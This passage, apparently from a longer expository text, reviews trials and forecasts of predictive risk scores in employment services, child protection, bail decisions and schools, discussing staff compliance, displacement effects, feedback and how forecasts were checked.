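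The control group's choices were very different from the system's recommendations, so caseworkers had not already reached the same conclusions on their own. Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or feared that a binding version would follow. Canadian staff had seen a similar system as a threat to their jobs, and it never went into use. Caseworkers may also have had goals other than the outcome the system predicted. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, about 25% of Swiss caseworkers named rapid reintegration as their main goal, while 35% named long-run reintegration and 40% named improving the client's personal situation. A prediction of employment over the next twelve months would be of limited use to most of them.

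The researchers recommend paying caseworkers to follow the predictions during a pilot. That could show whether the recommendations help clients, which this trial could not do because hardly anyone's programme changed. But a service that does not plan to keep paying caseworkers could not take its allocation model from such a pilot.

### What a wrong allocation model costs

In the running example, full compliance would lower LTU from 40.8% to 39.6%, and half compliance would lower it only to 40.2%. If caseworkers responded as the Swiss caseworkers did, LTU would stay at 40.8%, and an agency that had assumed full compliance would have paid for a scoring system that did not reduce LTU.

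The same problem affects the forecasts from the Swiss records of 2003, in which the computer assigned every programme place. In 2005, Swiss caseworkers saw similar information and carried on as before. If caseworkers had responded to the simulated policy in the same way, none of the forecast fall in LTU would have happened, even if the estimates of programme effects were accurate.

A single compliance rate may also be too simple. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), by Christopher Wildeman and three colleagues, analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and did not account for context, and they rarely changed their decisions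 to match it. Wildeman and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool.

A forecaster would represent this by letting λ vary with the score, with values near zero for middling scores. If employment caseworkers behave the same way, this would undermine an Austrian-style policy more than a Flemish-style one, because the Austrian-style policy relies on staff acting on middling scores.

### Two trials in child protection

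In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. For a random half of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the chance that the child would be taken into foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20.

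The score summarised the family's history and did not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to look at it, but training stressed that they should not decide by the score alone. The law required teams to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and a family with a long history did not need a visit if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, about twice the rate at which Swiss caseworkers opened their predictions. Colorado teams could learn the score more easily because someone typically read it aloud during the meeting.

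Children whose teams had access to the scores went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The 95% interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. (An earlier version of the paper reported a 29% fall.) An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six components in advance but not how to combine them, and counting the distinct visits instead gives p = 0.10. The evidence of a benefit is encouraging but not strong.

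The teams did not achieve this by following the score. Access to it hardly changed how often they investigated families at any level of risk. An early draft reported that teams with the score investigated slightly fewer high-risk families, but the result was only marginally significant. Grimon and Mills now attribute it to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings. The notes show that staff never used the tool in those meetings, so the score can't have caused the result, and Grimon and Mills have removed these children from the analysis.

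*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised supervisors' access to a risk score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

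| | Swiss employment offices | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the score | Individual caseworkers | Teams of about five | Supervisors |
| What the researchers randomised | Caseworkers | Households | Access for each referral |
| Guidance | Prefer the best-rated programmes, with full discretion | Consult the score, but don't decide by it alone | Score shown beside the case records, with discretion |
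| Change in decisions | None found | Same rates at each score, but different children | More services and placements at the highest risk |
| Change in outcomes | None found | Fewer injury admissions | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

The two child protection trials are hard to compare on outcomes. Maltreatment reports, unlike hospital admissions, depend on who decides to report a family. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports fell by 5%, which was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills consider such reports a noisy measure because they depend on who has contact with the child. In Northampton, reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care had left the homes that people were reporting. Preventing further harm at home is one purpose of a placement, but counting reports does not show whether the children are better off.

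The guidance may explain some of the difference in decisions. Colorado staff had learned that a high score was not in itself a reason to investigate, and many of the highest-scoring families had been investigated recently. But the trials also differ in the decision, the people making it and the county, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the guidance. An agency can't safely take its allocation model from another agency's trial, even if both agencies work in the same field.

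The unit of randomisation matters too. The Colorado researchers kept each household in the same group if someone reported it again. According to Grimon and Mills, a related trial in Douglas County randomised by team and day, so the more often a family was reported, the more likely it was to have been scored at least once. This made the groups more alike, and together with disruption from the pandemic, it left the trial unable to detect effects on children. At an employment office, the two groups would also compete for places. If caseworkers with the score claimed more places for high-risk clients, the others would have fewer to give, and the comparison would overstate the effect of giving everyone the score.

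### When a score changes what staff notice

In the Colorado trial, teams with the score investigated children at each level of risk at nearly the same rates as before. Even a forecaster who had known these rates exactly in advance would have predicted no change, because every weight in the reweighting estimator would have been close to 1. Yet harm appears to have fallen, because the teams chose different children from among those with the same scores.

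Grimon and Mills support this explanation by looking at children whom the teams did not investigate. Randomisation made the two groups equally at risk initially, and an uninvestigated child generally got no visit that could have changed the outcome. So if these children did better in the group with the score, the teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. The uninvestigated children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, though this difference was only marginally significant. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of investigated cases with the score and 6% without it.

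The teams' notes suggest how the score may have helped. When teams could see the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing such as "new" or "prior". Because the score summarised the family's history, staff may have spent less effort looking it up and more on comparing the new allegation with it. The reduction in harm also came almost entirely from cases in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But the changes in wording are small, and the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to think about family history.

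The running example shows how this can defeat a forecast. Recall the half of high-risk clients who have a former employer to return to, with LTU rates of 40% without the programme and 35% with it, against 80% and 55% for the other half. When caseworkers ignored this fact and gave places to 10% of high-risk clients, 58.5% of all high-risk clients became long-term unemployed. Suppose a score now saves them from reading through the work history, and they use the time to ask about former employers. They still give places to 10% of high-risk clients, but only to those with no employer to return to. Out of every 100 high-risk clients, the expected number who become long-term unemployed is now

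50 × 40% + 40 × 80% + 10 × 55% = 57.5.

Overall LTU falls from 40.8% to 40.4%, a third of the gain expected from the full new ranking, although the allocation model has not changed. Giving the places to clients with a former employer would instead raise LTU to 41.2%. The formula gives 40.8% in both cases.

Reweighting old decisions can't reproduce either result, because the old records don't show which clients had a former employer. More detailed features can partly help. In Colorado, the children investigated with the score also had a somewhat higher *predicted* risk of harm, based on family history, details of the report and past hospital visits. A forecaster with all these features could have seen some of the shift in the measured decisions. But the child protection teams did not have the hospital records, and an agency can't know before deployment which facts a score will make its staff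 notice. If such a shift seems likely, the agency needs a trial that follows outcomes as well as decisions, even though this takes more cases and more time.

### Staff alone, staff with the score, and the score alone

A trial that records outcomes can also show whether staff do better with a score than without it, and give some evidence on whether the score would do better alone. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied all three options in Utah, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release a person without cash bail. For a random half of defendants, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores with a recommendation. The analysis covers 9,855 people.

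The score changed the judges' decisions only when it recommended release. In those cases, they released 20% of defendants when they didn't see the score and 28% when they did, which is about a tenth of the way to full compliance. Where it recommended against release, they released about 15% in both groups. One-sided compliance like this would undermine the policy at an employment office with a fixed number of places. Suppose caseworkers in the running example agree that high-risk clients should get more places but won't take any from low-risk clients. Low-risk clients then keep 12 of every 16 places, high-risk clients keep the four they already have, and LTU doesn't change.

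The simplest way to compare judges with and without the score is by the overall rate of rearrest within two years. The published figures imply rates of 17.1% with the score and 16.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison needs no assumption about how judges chose whom to release. But it doesn't show how many people had to pay bail even though they would not have been rearrested if released, because nobody observes what those people would have done.

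Randomisation gets around this, as Imai and colleagues explain in extending earlier work by Ben-Michael and others. In each group,

unnecessary bail = share who would not be rearrested if released − share released and not rearrested.

The first term on the right is unknown, but it is the same in both groups because assignment was random, so it cancels when we subtract one group from the other. The second term is in the records.

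| Share of all defendants | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and not rearrested | 16.1% | 20.6% |
| Released and rearrested | 2.2% | 3.0% |

For every 1,000 defendants, showing judges the score spared about 45 people unnecessary bail and led to about 8 more cases in which a released person was rearrested. Judges therefore did better with the score if one such rearrest is less than about five times as bad as one unnecessary bail. The ratio is imprecise because the standard error on the 8 cases is about 3. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing, but less plausible at an employment office, where a caseworker might discourage a client by telling him he is high-risk.

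This way of counting treats bail as justified whenever a released person would have been rearrested, even if bail would not have prevented the rearrest. A *triage score* would use predictions under each decision to distinguish people who would be rearrested only without bail from those who would be rearrested either way or only with bail. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so Imai and colleagues restrict how the values placed on the two outcomes can combine. They then vary the weights on the harm of bail, the harm of a rearrest after bail and the regret attached to the outcome a different decision would have produced. As the weight on the harm of bail rises, judges with the score do better than judges alone for more combinations. For other combinations, judges alone do better or the data don't show which does better.

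The score alone is harder to assess because no judge simply followed it. In 53% of the control group's cases, the score recommended release and the judge set bail, so the trial doesn't show what these people would have done if released. Imai and colleagues assume that judges' decisions were unconfounded given the files. This assumption is unusually well supported because they obtained the charges, criminal histories and police statements that the judges read. They still had to use a language model to turn the statements into numbers, which may lose details that mattered to a judge. Few employment services could make the same assumption, because their caseworkers meet clients in person.

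Grimon and Mills used bounds instead. They imagined a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, and made assumptions that favoured it:

- *Staff and the rule agree.* The recorded outcome stands.
- *Staff investigated, but the rule would not.* The child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- *The rule would investigate, but staff did not.* The investigation would have reduced the child's harm index by a fixed amount, which the researchers varied, down to the lowest possible value.

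Even so, the estimated harm was slightly lower when staff decided with the score than under the rule, unless an investigation reduced harm by more than a full standard deviation. That would be a very large effect, about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The difference in harm between the two systems was not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that staff with the score "outperformed" automation is too strong about harm. But the assumptions favoured the rule, which makes it less likely that the rule would have been much better.

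The evidence is clearer about who would have been investigated. Under the rule, Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated significantly more often than they were by staff without the score, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them. Grimon and Mills also considered a milder policy, in which staff must investigate every child with the top score. Top-scoring children left uninvestigated by staff who could not see the score went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with only 0.1 for those left uninvestigated by staff who could see it. Staff who could see the score were already finding many of the children the requirement would be meant to catch, so it would have added investigations for a comparatively modest gain.

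## Whether programme effects and the client population stay the same

A trial can show which clients staff will choose, but the forecast still uses outcome rates from old records. Those rates apply only if programmes continue to have the same effects and the same kinds of client keep arriving.

In the running example, LTU falls from 40.8% to 39.6% because a programme place lowers a high-risk client's risk by 15 points. Suppose the effect halves to 7.5 points once the service aims the programme at high-risk clients. Their LTU rate is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 52.5% = 57%, and overall LTU is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 57% = 40.8%, so the forecast reduction does not occur. The gender gap still narrows, but to 5.4 points instead of 4.8.

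### Jobs that someone else would have had

Programme effects can change through *displacement*, in which a programme helps its participants win jobs that other people would otherwise have had. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) explains displacement with a model of job search. In the model, θ is the number of vacancies divided by the total search effort of the unemployed. An ordinary job seeker finds work at a rate f(θ), which rises with θ. Counselling makes a person's search e times as productive, so she finds work at the rate e · f(θ). But counselling also adds to total search effort, which lowers θ for everyone unless firms open new vacancies in proportion.

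If firms open enough extra jobs for the participants, nobody loses. If the number of jobs is fixed, participants gain exactly what others lose. Crépon and colleagues expect a result between these two, because each extra worker usually adds less to a firm's output than the last. They also expect participants to take more jobs from other people when jobs are scarce.

An ordinary randomised trial can't detect displacement, because it compares participants with non-participants in the same town. If the programme harms the non-participants, that harm makes the programme look more effective. To measure displacement, a trial needs some towns where nobody takes part.

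Crépon and colleagues ran such a trial in the areas of 235 French employment offices. They sorted the areas into 47 groups of five similar ones and, within each group, randomly chose which area would offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. They then chose who would receive the offer in each area by lottery. Eligible job seekers were under 30, had at least two years of higher education, and had typically been out of work for six months or more. The programme was intensive counselling from a private agency, which received a quarter of its fee at enrolment and the rest only if the client found and kept a job lasting over six months.

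The main analysis covers 11,806 people who were not working when the trial began. Eight months later, people offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But the people not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme (significant only at the 10% level). Compared with having no programme, an offer therefore raised the chance of a stable job by about 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

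About 43% of the unemployed people who received an offer took it up, and those who declined faced the same extra competition as everyone else. For every 1,000 people who took part, Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 found a stable job because of the programme and 48 others lost out on one. They warn against taking the net loss literally, since the uncertainty range easily includes zero. A comparison within areas would have produced an estimate of 57 jobs gained.

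The trial is weaker evidence on how displacement grows with programme size. Losses did not differ significantly between areas that offered the programme to 25% of eligible people and those that offered it to 75%, but eligible people made up only 19% of the young job seekers in their occupations. The share of competing job seekers who were treated therefore differed by less than 10 percentage points. The losses also appeared among men but not women, which the researchers had not predicted and could only partly explain. An agency forecasting a gender gap would need to know whether this pattern is real.

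*Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) reports a Swedish trial with a similar design and a broader group of clients. The researchers randomly chose 36 of 72 employment offices to offer extra caseworker meetings to about half of their newly unemployed clients. Displacement could have occurred simply because caseworkers neglected their other clients to make time for these meetings. The records largely rule this out, because the other clients had as many meetings and received as many vacancy suggestions as before.

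*Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller and colleagues, 2018) studied a compulsory Danish programme of job search training and frequent meetings. Two counties assigned new claimants to the programme by date of birth, and the study compared changes in those counties with changes in other counties.

| | France | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Stable job after 8 months | Left unemployment within 3 months | Left unemployment within 3 months |
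| Treated, compared with untreated in the same areas | +2.5 | +9.2 | +3.4 |
| Untreated, compared with people in areas without the programme | −2.1 | −3.3 | −1.5 |
| Treated, compared with people in areas without the programme | +0.4 | +5.9 | +1.8 |

(Figures are in percentage points, and the Swedish ones differ slightly from their sum because of rounding.)

The Danish estimate of displacement is the least secure. Both counties volunteered, and because there were only two, any local event that slowed hiring would look like displacement. The Swedish estimate comes from randomised offices, but its standard error is 0.6 points even after the researchers used data from earlier years to make it more precise.

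Cheung and colleagues conclude that the Swedish programme helped overall, because the treated gained slightly more than the untreated lost. This is true for leaving unemployment within three months, where the average gain across both groups was 0.25 points. But over the first year, the treated had 1.8 fewer days of unemployment and the untreated had 4.2 more, which averages to about one extra day per client. Neither average is statistically distinguishable from zero.

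Crépon and colleagues cite two studies that found little or no displacement. An evaluation of Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people found no significant effect on untreated young people in the same areas. The other study was an experiment in an online marketplace for freelance work. Neither study randomised the share of people treated in each market, so the French and Swedish results deserve more weight.

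All three programmes in the table provided job search assistance. A vocational course might displace fewer people if it prepares workers for vacancies that employers could not otherwise fill. But Crépon and colleagues cite some evidence against relying on this, from a non-experimental study of a French training programme whose effect shrank as more of the local unemployed took part.

The case for displacement is also weaker at twelve months, the point that matters for LTU. In France, the programme's effects had disappeared by then, and in Denmark the untreated were 1.3 points more likely to have left unemployment than the comparison predicted. People who miss out on one job to a programme participant may find another a few months later. Whether that delay pushes them past twelve months depends on how long they had already been unemployed.

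### What displacement does to the forecast

Programme effects are not stable if there is displacement, meaning that clients with places gain at the expense of competitors without them, because each client's risk then depends on how many of her competitors have places. The old records already include any displacement caused by the old places, so displacement is less of a threat to the forecast when a service reallocates a fixed number of places than when it adds more.

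Moving places is not free of danger, though. In the running example, the old places appear to prevent 1.2 cases of LTU per 100 clients, and the new ranking would appear to prevent 2.4. If a fraction δ of the apparent gains always comes at the expense of other clients, then

true fall in LTU = (1 − δ) × 1.2 points.

With δ at one half, LTU falls to 40.2% instead of 39.6%. The Swedish figures for leaving unemployment within three months imply a δ of about five-sixths, in which case LTU would fall by only 0.2 points. This is a rough guide at best, because the Swedish estimate is imprecise and is for a different outcome.

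The fraction may also rise when a service concentrates places on one kind of client. If high-risk clients compete mostly with each other, those left without a place under the new ranking face much stronger competition. Suppose their LTU rate rises from 60% to 65% while participants stay at 45%. The average for high-risk clients is then 57%, and overall LTU is again 40.8%. An evaluator who compared high-risk clients with and without a place would find that a place lowers risk by 20 points, and might report that the programme had become more effective.

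Some evidence suggests that people compete mainly with others like themselves. In Sweden, clients outside the trial's target group, such as newly arrived immigrants, seemed unaffected. In France, the loss of longer fixed-term contracts was about three times as large in occupations where educated job seekers made up most of the competition, but this pattern didn't appear for stable jobs in general.

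Low-risk clients would face less competition from participants, which would help the policy. In the extreme case, where each class of client competes for its own fixed set of jobs, the LTU rates stay at 29% and 58.5% regardless of who gets the programme places, so reallocating places cannot change the overall rate or the gender gap.

If the two classes compete for the same jobs, displacement can instead transfer work from low-risk clients to high-risk ones. Some agencies would welcome that, and Cheung and colleagues note that displacement may be acceptable if it helps people with a weak attachment to the labour market at the expense of those close to finding a job. In their data, the direct gains tended to be larger for people with little education or long histories of unemployment, while the losses were spread more evenly. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

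The people displaced might also be school leavers or workers changing jobs rather than clients. The LTU forecast would then be correct, but the benefit to society would be smaller than it implies.

Expansions are much more exposed. A trial that treats a fraction t of job seekers estimates the difference between treated and untreated people at that t. A government considering a programme for everyone needs a different quantity, as Gautier and colleagues point out:

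E[Y¹ | t = 1] − E[Y⁰ | t = 0],

which is the average outcome if everyone takes part minus the average if nobody does. No area in their data treated everyone, so they fitted a model of the labour market to the trial's results and used it to simulate a full expansion. In the model, participants had a 24% chance of finding work each month when 30% of job seekers took part, compared with 19% for others. But moving from no participants to full participation changed the monthly chance by −0.3 points, which is not significantly different from zero.

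The simulated expansion also raised government spending on the unemployed by 4%, although an ordinary calculation gives a saving of about 14,000 kroner per participant. That calculation multiplies the reduction in participants' time unemployed by the cost of benefits, then subtracts the cost of the programme.

Cheung and colleagues adapted the same model to Sweden and got a more favourable result, with a full expansion lowering the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Such simulations are sensitive to their assumptions. Gautier and colleagues had to guess what share of Danish job seekers were in the programme during the trial, and raising their guess from 30% to 50% changed the simulated effect from a small rise in unemployment to a fall. Employers may also respond by advertising more jobs. In Sweden, the number of advertised vacancies did not change in the first months of the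 trial, but that autumn it was about 7% higher in the areas with the programme, a difference that was borderline statistically significant. In the journal version of the study, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) say that the overall verdict depends partly on whether firms respond this way.

The same problem could also affect the Swiss forecasts with five times as many places. Zezulka and Genin cite the French trial as an example of how the assumption of stable effects might not hold.

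### Crowded courses and different classmates

A programme can also lose its effect without any competition for jobs. If a service doubles a course's intake, it may have to hire less experienced teachers or run larger classes. The Swedish trial gives a hint of how much such changes could matter. Offices were randomly assigned to offer individual meetings in person, individual meetings by phone or online, or seminars for 10 to 15 people. These raised the share of participants who left unemployment within three months by 4.3, 3.4 and 2.4 percentage points respectively.

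Caseworkers in the individual meetings pointed clients to more vacancies, but those running seminars did not, presumably because they had no time to discuss openings with each person. The differences in exits could be due to chance, since the standard errors are about one point each, and the seminars also followed a different programme. Still, a service that plans to expand by having each caseworker serve more clients should not assume that the old effect will persist.

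Reallocating places changes the mix of clients in each class, even if no places are added. In the running example, three-quarters of participants used to be low-risk, so a typical class of 16 had four high-risk clients. Under the new ranking, all 16 would be high-risk. The old rate of 45% describes high-risk clients in mixed classes. Without low-risk classmates, they might lose the contacts and encouragement of people with better prospects, or they might benefit from a teacher who can pitch the course at their level.

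This is a problem of overlap, because if the decision is defined as "a place in a class of high-risk clients", nobody in the records ever received it. A service could get some idea of the effect by comparing past classes that had more or fewer high-risk clients, provided caseworkers did not choose the mix deliberately. If no past class comes close to the new mix, the service would need to run a pilot.

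### Who comes back

A policy can also change who registers later, contrary to the assumption of no feedback. If a course helps a client find lasting work, she may never return. If she gets a six-month contract instead, she may be back within the year, with a more recent job on her record than she would otherwise have had. That job may lower her risk score even if her prospects are unchanged.

Effects on skills could build up over several spells of unemployment. If clients without training lose skills and return at higher risk, a policy that withholds training from the highest-risk clients will keep increasing the number of high-risk clients. Zezulka and Genin cite Scher and colleagues (2023), who modelled how using statistical profiling to allocate programmes affects skill levels in the long term.

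An employment service sees many of the same people repeatedly. New clients in the Swedish trial had spent an average of about 230 days unemployed over the previous four years, even though the trial excluded anyone unemployed in the last three months. Danish claimants had drawn benefits for an average of nine or ten weeks of the previous year. Zezulka and Genin hope that feedback is small because far more people are employed than unemployed. But new clients are not a random draw from the employed, so the size of that group is a poor guide to how much a service's past decisions shape its future intake.

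A better argument for their conclusion is that even strong feedback may change the total only slightly. Suppose half of the clients in the running example have been there before, and those who were long-term unemployed last time always return as high-risk, while the rest return as low-risk. With the number of places fixed, each extra high-risk client in place of a low-risk one adds 60% − 30% = 30 points of risk. The policy's first-round gain of 1.2 points improves the next intake, which lowers LTU by a further 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.18 points, and so on. The long-run gain is

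1.2 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 1.4 points.

Here feedback adds 0.2 points to the gain, and this takes years. It would add much more at an office where nearly all clients are returners and past unemployment almost determines their prospects. With 90% returners and an 80-point difference in risk, the long-run gain would be more than three times the first-round gain. Harm would grow in the same way, so if a policy raises LTU at such an office, its first-year results will understate the long-run damage.

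### Clients who know the rule

People can also respond to a programme before it reaches them. In the Danish trial, claimants assigned to the programme received a letter about it after about a week and a half, several weeks before the first session. Earlier studies of the trial, which Gautier and colleagues review, found that participants were already leaving unemployment faster during those weeks. The programme also had the largest effect on people with the longest journey to it. Both findings suggest that some people found work partly to avoid taking part.

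If the letter is the only trigger, an analyst can treat it as part of the decision, and the old records will include its effect. But with a published ranking, clients can guess what is coming before anyone decides. In the running example, a lottery gives places to 40% of high-risk clients. If the course is compulsory and unpopular, all high-risk clients have a reason to look for work quickly. If this lowered the LTU rate of those who don't get a place from 60% to 58%, overall LTU would fall to 39.1%, half a point below the forecast.

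A popular course gives people the opposite incentive. Clients might put off accepting a job until the service announces who has a place, or game the score. How far they can game it depends on the inputs. Clients can easily exaggerate an answer on an intake form, but they would find it much harder to change an employment history that the service takes from tax or insurance records. A service could list the inputs that clients report themselves and check, before deployment, how much the ranking would change if everyone gave the highest-scoring answers.

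### Recessions

These changes are distinct from those that would have happened anyway. Between the year before the Danish trial and the trial itself, the unemployment rate fell from 6.1% to 5.0% in the two trial counties and from 5.7% to 4.8% in the comparison counties, so most of the improvement in the trial counties was not due to the programme.

A forecast that holds other things equal can ignore such shocks only if they don't change the effects of programmes. The French trial suggests that they sometimes do. Its later participants were looking for work after the 2008 recession had begun. Among those in areas that already had high unemployment, people who weren't offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than their counterparts in areas without it. Elsewhere the loss was not significantly different from zero. The apparent benefit of taking part was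 also largest in the high-unemployment areas, where the programme most reduced other people's chances of a stable job. It was 14.5 points there, compared with 3.6 elsewhere.

The same pattern appeared in Sweden in calmer times. Displacement lowered the share of untreated clients who left unemployment within three months by 3.0 percentage points where local unemployment was above the median, but by only 0.1 points where it was below. The direct effect did not differ significantly between the two settings.

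An analyst who forecasts with other things equal therefore has to specify the conditions being held constant. A forecast based on records from a boom can overstate the net gain from the same policy in a slump, even after the analyst has allowed for everyone's higher risk. A service with records from both good and bad years could estimate programme effects separately for each, but these estimates would still come from comparisons within local markets and would miss the displacement. The service could instead calculate the forecast with a low δ for a strong labour market and a high δ for a weak one, and check whether the policy is worth adopting in both.

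## Forecasts and scores checked after deployment

Once a service starts using a score, it can compare its forecast with what happened, but a mismatch is hard to interpret. If the service forecast an LTU rate of 39.6% and observes 42%, caseworkers may have ignored the score, the programme may have lost its effect, or a recession may have begun. The forecast could also match the observed rate only because two errors cancelled out.

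Nobody can check the Swiss forecasts this way, because Zezulka and Genin simulated new policies for people who had registered in 2003. The evaluations of deployed scores discussed below measure effects but don't compare them to an earlier numerical forecast. The closest tests of such forecasts come from two school policies that did not use risk scores.

### Boston's school places

Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work*, scored their own forecasts for a reform of school admissions in Boston. Families there rank the schools they want, and a computer assigns the places. Until 2013, most of a family's options lay in one of three large zones. The reform gave each family a list based on its address. For a typical applicant to the first of two kindergarten years, the reform removed 16 options, added three and kept nine. The forecasts appeared in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting,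 and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014), before anyone had data on families' choices under the new plan.

The method had three parts, which resemble the parts of Zezulka and Genin's formula. Pathak and Shi predicted who would apply from the previous four years of applications. They predicted how families would rank schools from a model of old rankings, in which family i's liking for programme j is

u_ij = δ_s + Σ β_k · x_ijk + ε_ij.

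Here δ_s is the school's general appeal, the x terms are facts such as walking distance and whether a sibling attends, and ε_ij is random taste. Finally, Pathak and Shi ran Boston's own assignment algorithm on the simulated rankings. They knew the allocation rule exactly, whereas an employment service has to assume how caseworkers will allocate places. The test therefore concerns the other two parts, the mix of applicants and the stability of people's behaviour.

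For each of 14 neighbourhoods, they forecast the chance of getting into a good school, the average distance to school and the number of children left without a place. Their benchmark was a rule of thumb that, apart from special cases such as siblings, families prefer the school in the better official tier, and the nearer of two schools in the same tier. The fitted model beat the rule of thumb for the first kindergarten year, but the rule of thumb was slightly better on two of the three outcomes for the second.

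Most of the error came from mispredicting who would apply. More children continued from the first year than expected, partly because the forecasters had misunderstood how the district recorded them. Fewer new children applied, although numbers had been rising. A separate office had also changed its English test, so fewer children were eligible for language programmes. When Pathak and Shi reran the forecast with the actual applicants, the fitted model did at least as well as the rule of thumb throughout. Refitting it to choices made after the reform hardly improved it, so families' preferences had changed little. The rule of thumb had done well in the second year only because its errors about choices offset the errors about applicants.

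This is encouraging for the assumption that effects are stable, though preferences for schools differ from the effects of a training course. It is also a reason for caution about assuming that the mix of people stays the same. Pathak and Shi could not tell whether new applications fell because there were fewer young children or because families had chosen other schools, so the reform may or may not have caused the drop.

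The wrong mix of applicants also affected comparisons between policies, which are usually safer to forecast than levels. Pathak and Shi compared the plans Boston had considered, and used the model with post-reform choices and applicants as the reference. The original type of forecast reversed 16% of the comparisons between pairs of plans. It would have reversed 5% with the right applicants, while the rule of thumb reversed nearly a third. The reference is a model because Boston adopted only one plan. Pathak and Shi think the city might have chosen differently with a better forecast of who would apply.

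### Mexico's school subsidy

PROGRESA, a Mexican programme, paid families to keep their children in school, and a randomised experiment measured its effects. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2002) fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children. They used data only from families who had not received the subsidy, which were the control group and the treatment group before the experiment began. They then predicted the subsidy's effects and compared the predictions with the experimental results. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), reports that the predicted effects tracked the experimental ones.

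No family in the data had received the subsidy, so the model relied on a theory of choice in place of overlap, as in Heckman's example of college attendance. Such a theory can go wrong, for example, if it infers how families respond to a subsidy from how they respond to the wages a child gives up by staying in school. In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) instead used data from villages with and without the programme. They found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in children's wages would have. A forecaster who assumed that families respond equally to the two would have predicted too small an effect.

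The Mexican test has one advantage over Boston's because the experiment had a control group. A bad harvest or a change in the population would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out. But researchers could still adjust the model after the experiment's results existed. Pathak and Shi published their forecasts before the outcome was known because knowing it can influence modelling decisions, even unconsciously.

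### A cut-off in Wisconsin's schools

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a score that predicts each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. The state labels pupils as low, moderate or high risk and recommends that schools attend to the high-risk group first. Among about 215,000 pupils, 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk.

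The score therefore ranked pupils well, but its predicted chances of graduating were consistently too low. A successful warning system would produce this pattern, as with the hospital readmission scores described earlier, but so would a badly fitted model. The size of the error also differed between groups. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils had scores of around 0.6. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would reach these White pupils before the non-White pupils, although both groups were equally at risk.

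To find out whether the labels changed anything, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design around the cut-offs between labels. A pupil gets the high-risk label if the score plus a margin of about 0.03 falls below 0.785. Call this adjusted score u, the cut-off c, and let H be 1 for pupils below it. For pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, the researchers fitted

Y = α + τ · H + γ · (u − c) + β · H · (u − c),

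where Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time. This draws a separate straight line on each side, and τ is the jump between the lines where they meet the cut-off. It measures the effect of the label if graduation would otherwise change smoothly with the score. A wider band includes more pupils and so reduces sampling error, but it increases the risk that a straight line fits badly.

| Change of label | Effect on graduation (points) | 95% interval | Pupils |
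|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But this result is consistent with both a forecast of no effect and a forecast of a ten-point gain. The study would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points.

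Data on more pupils would still not have shown which part of a forecast was wrong. If the label had no effect, schools may have ignored it, or they may have acted on it with help that didn't work. The first would refute an allocation model that assumes staff follow the score, and the second would refute an estimate of programme effects. According to Liu and colleagues, the state did not systematically record how schools responded to the scores.

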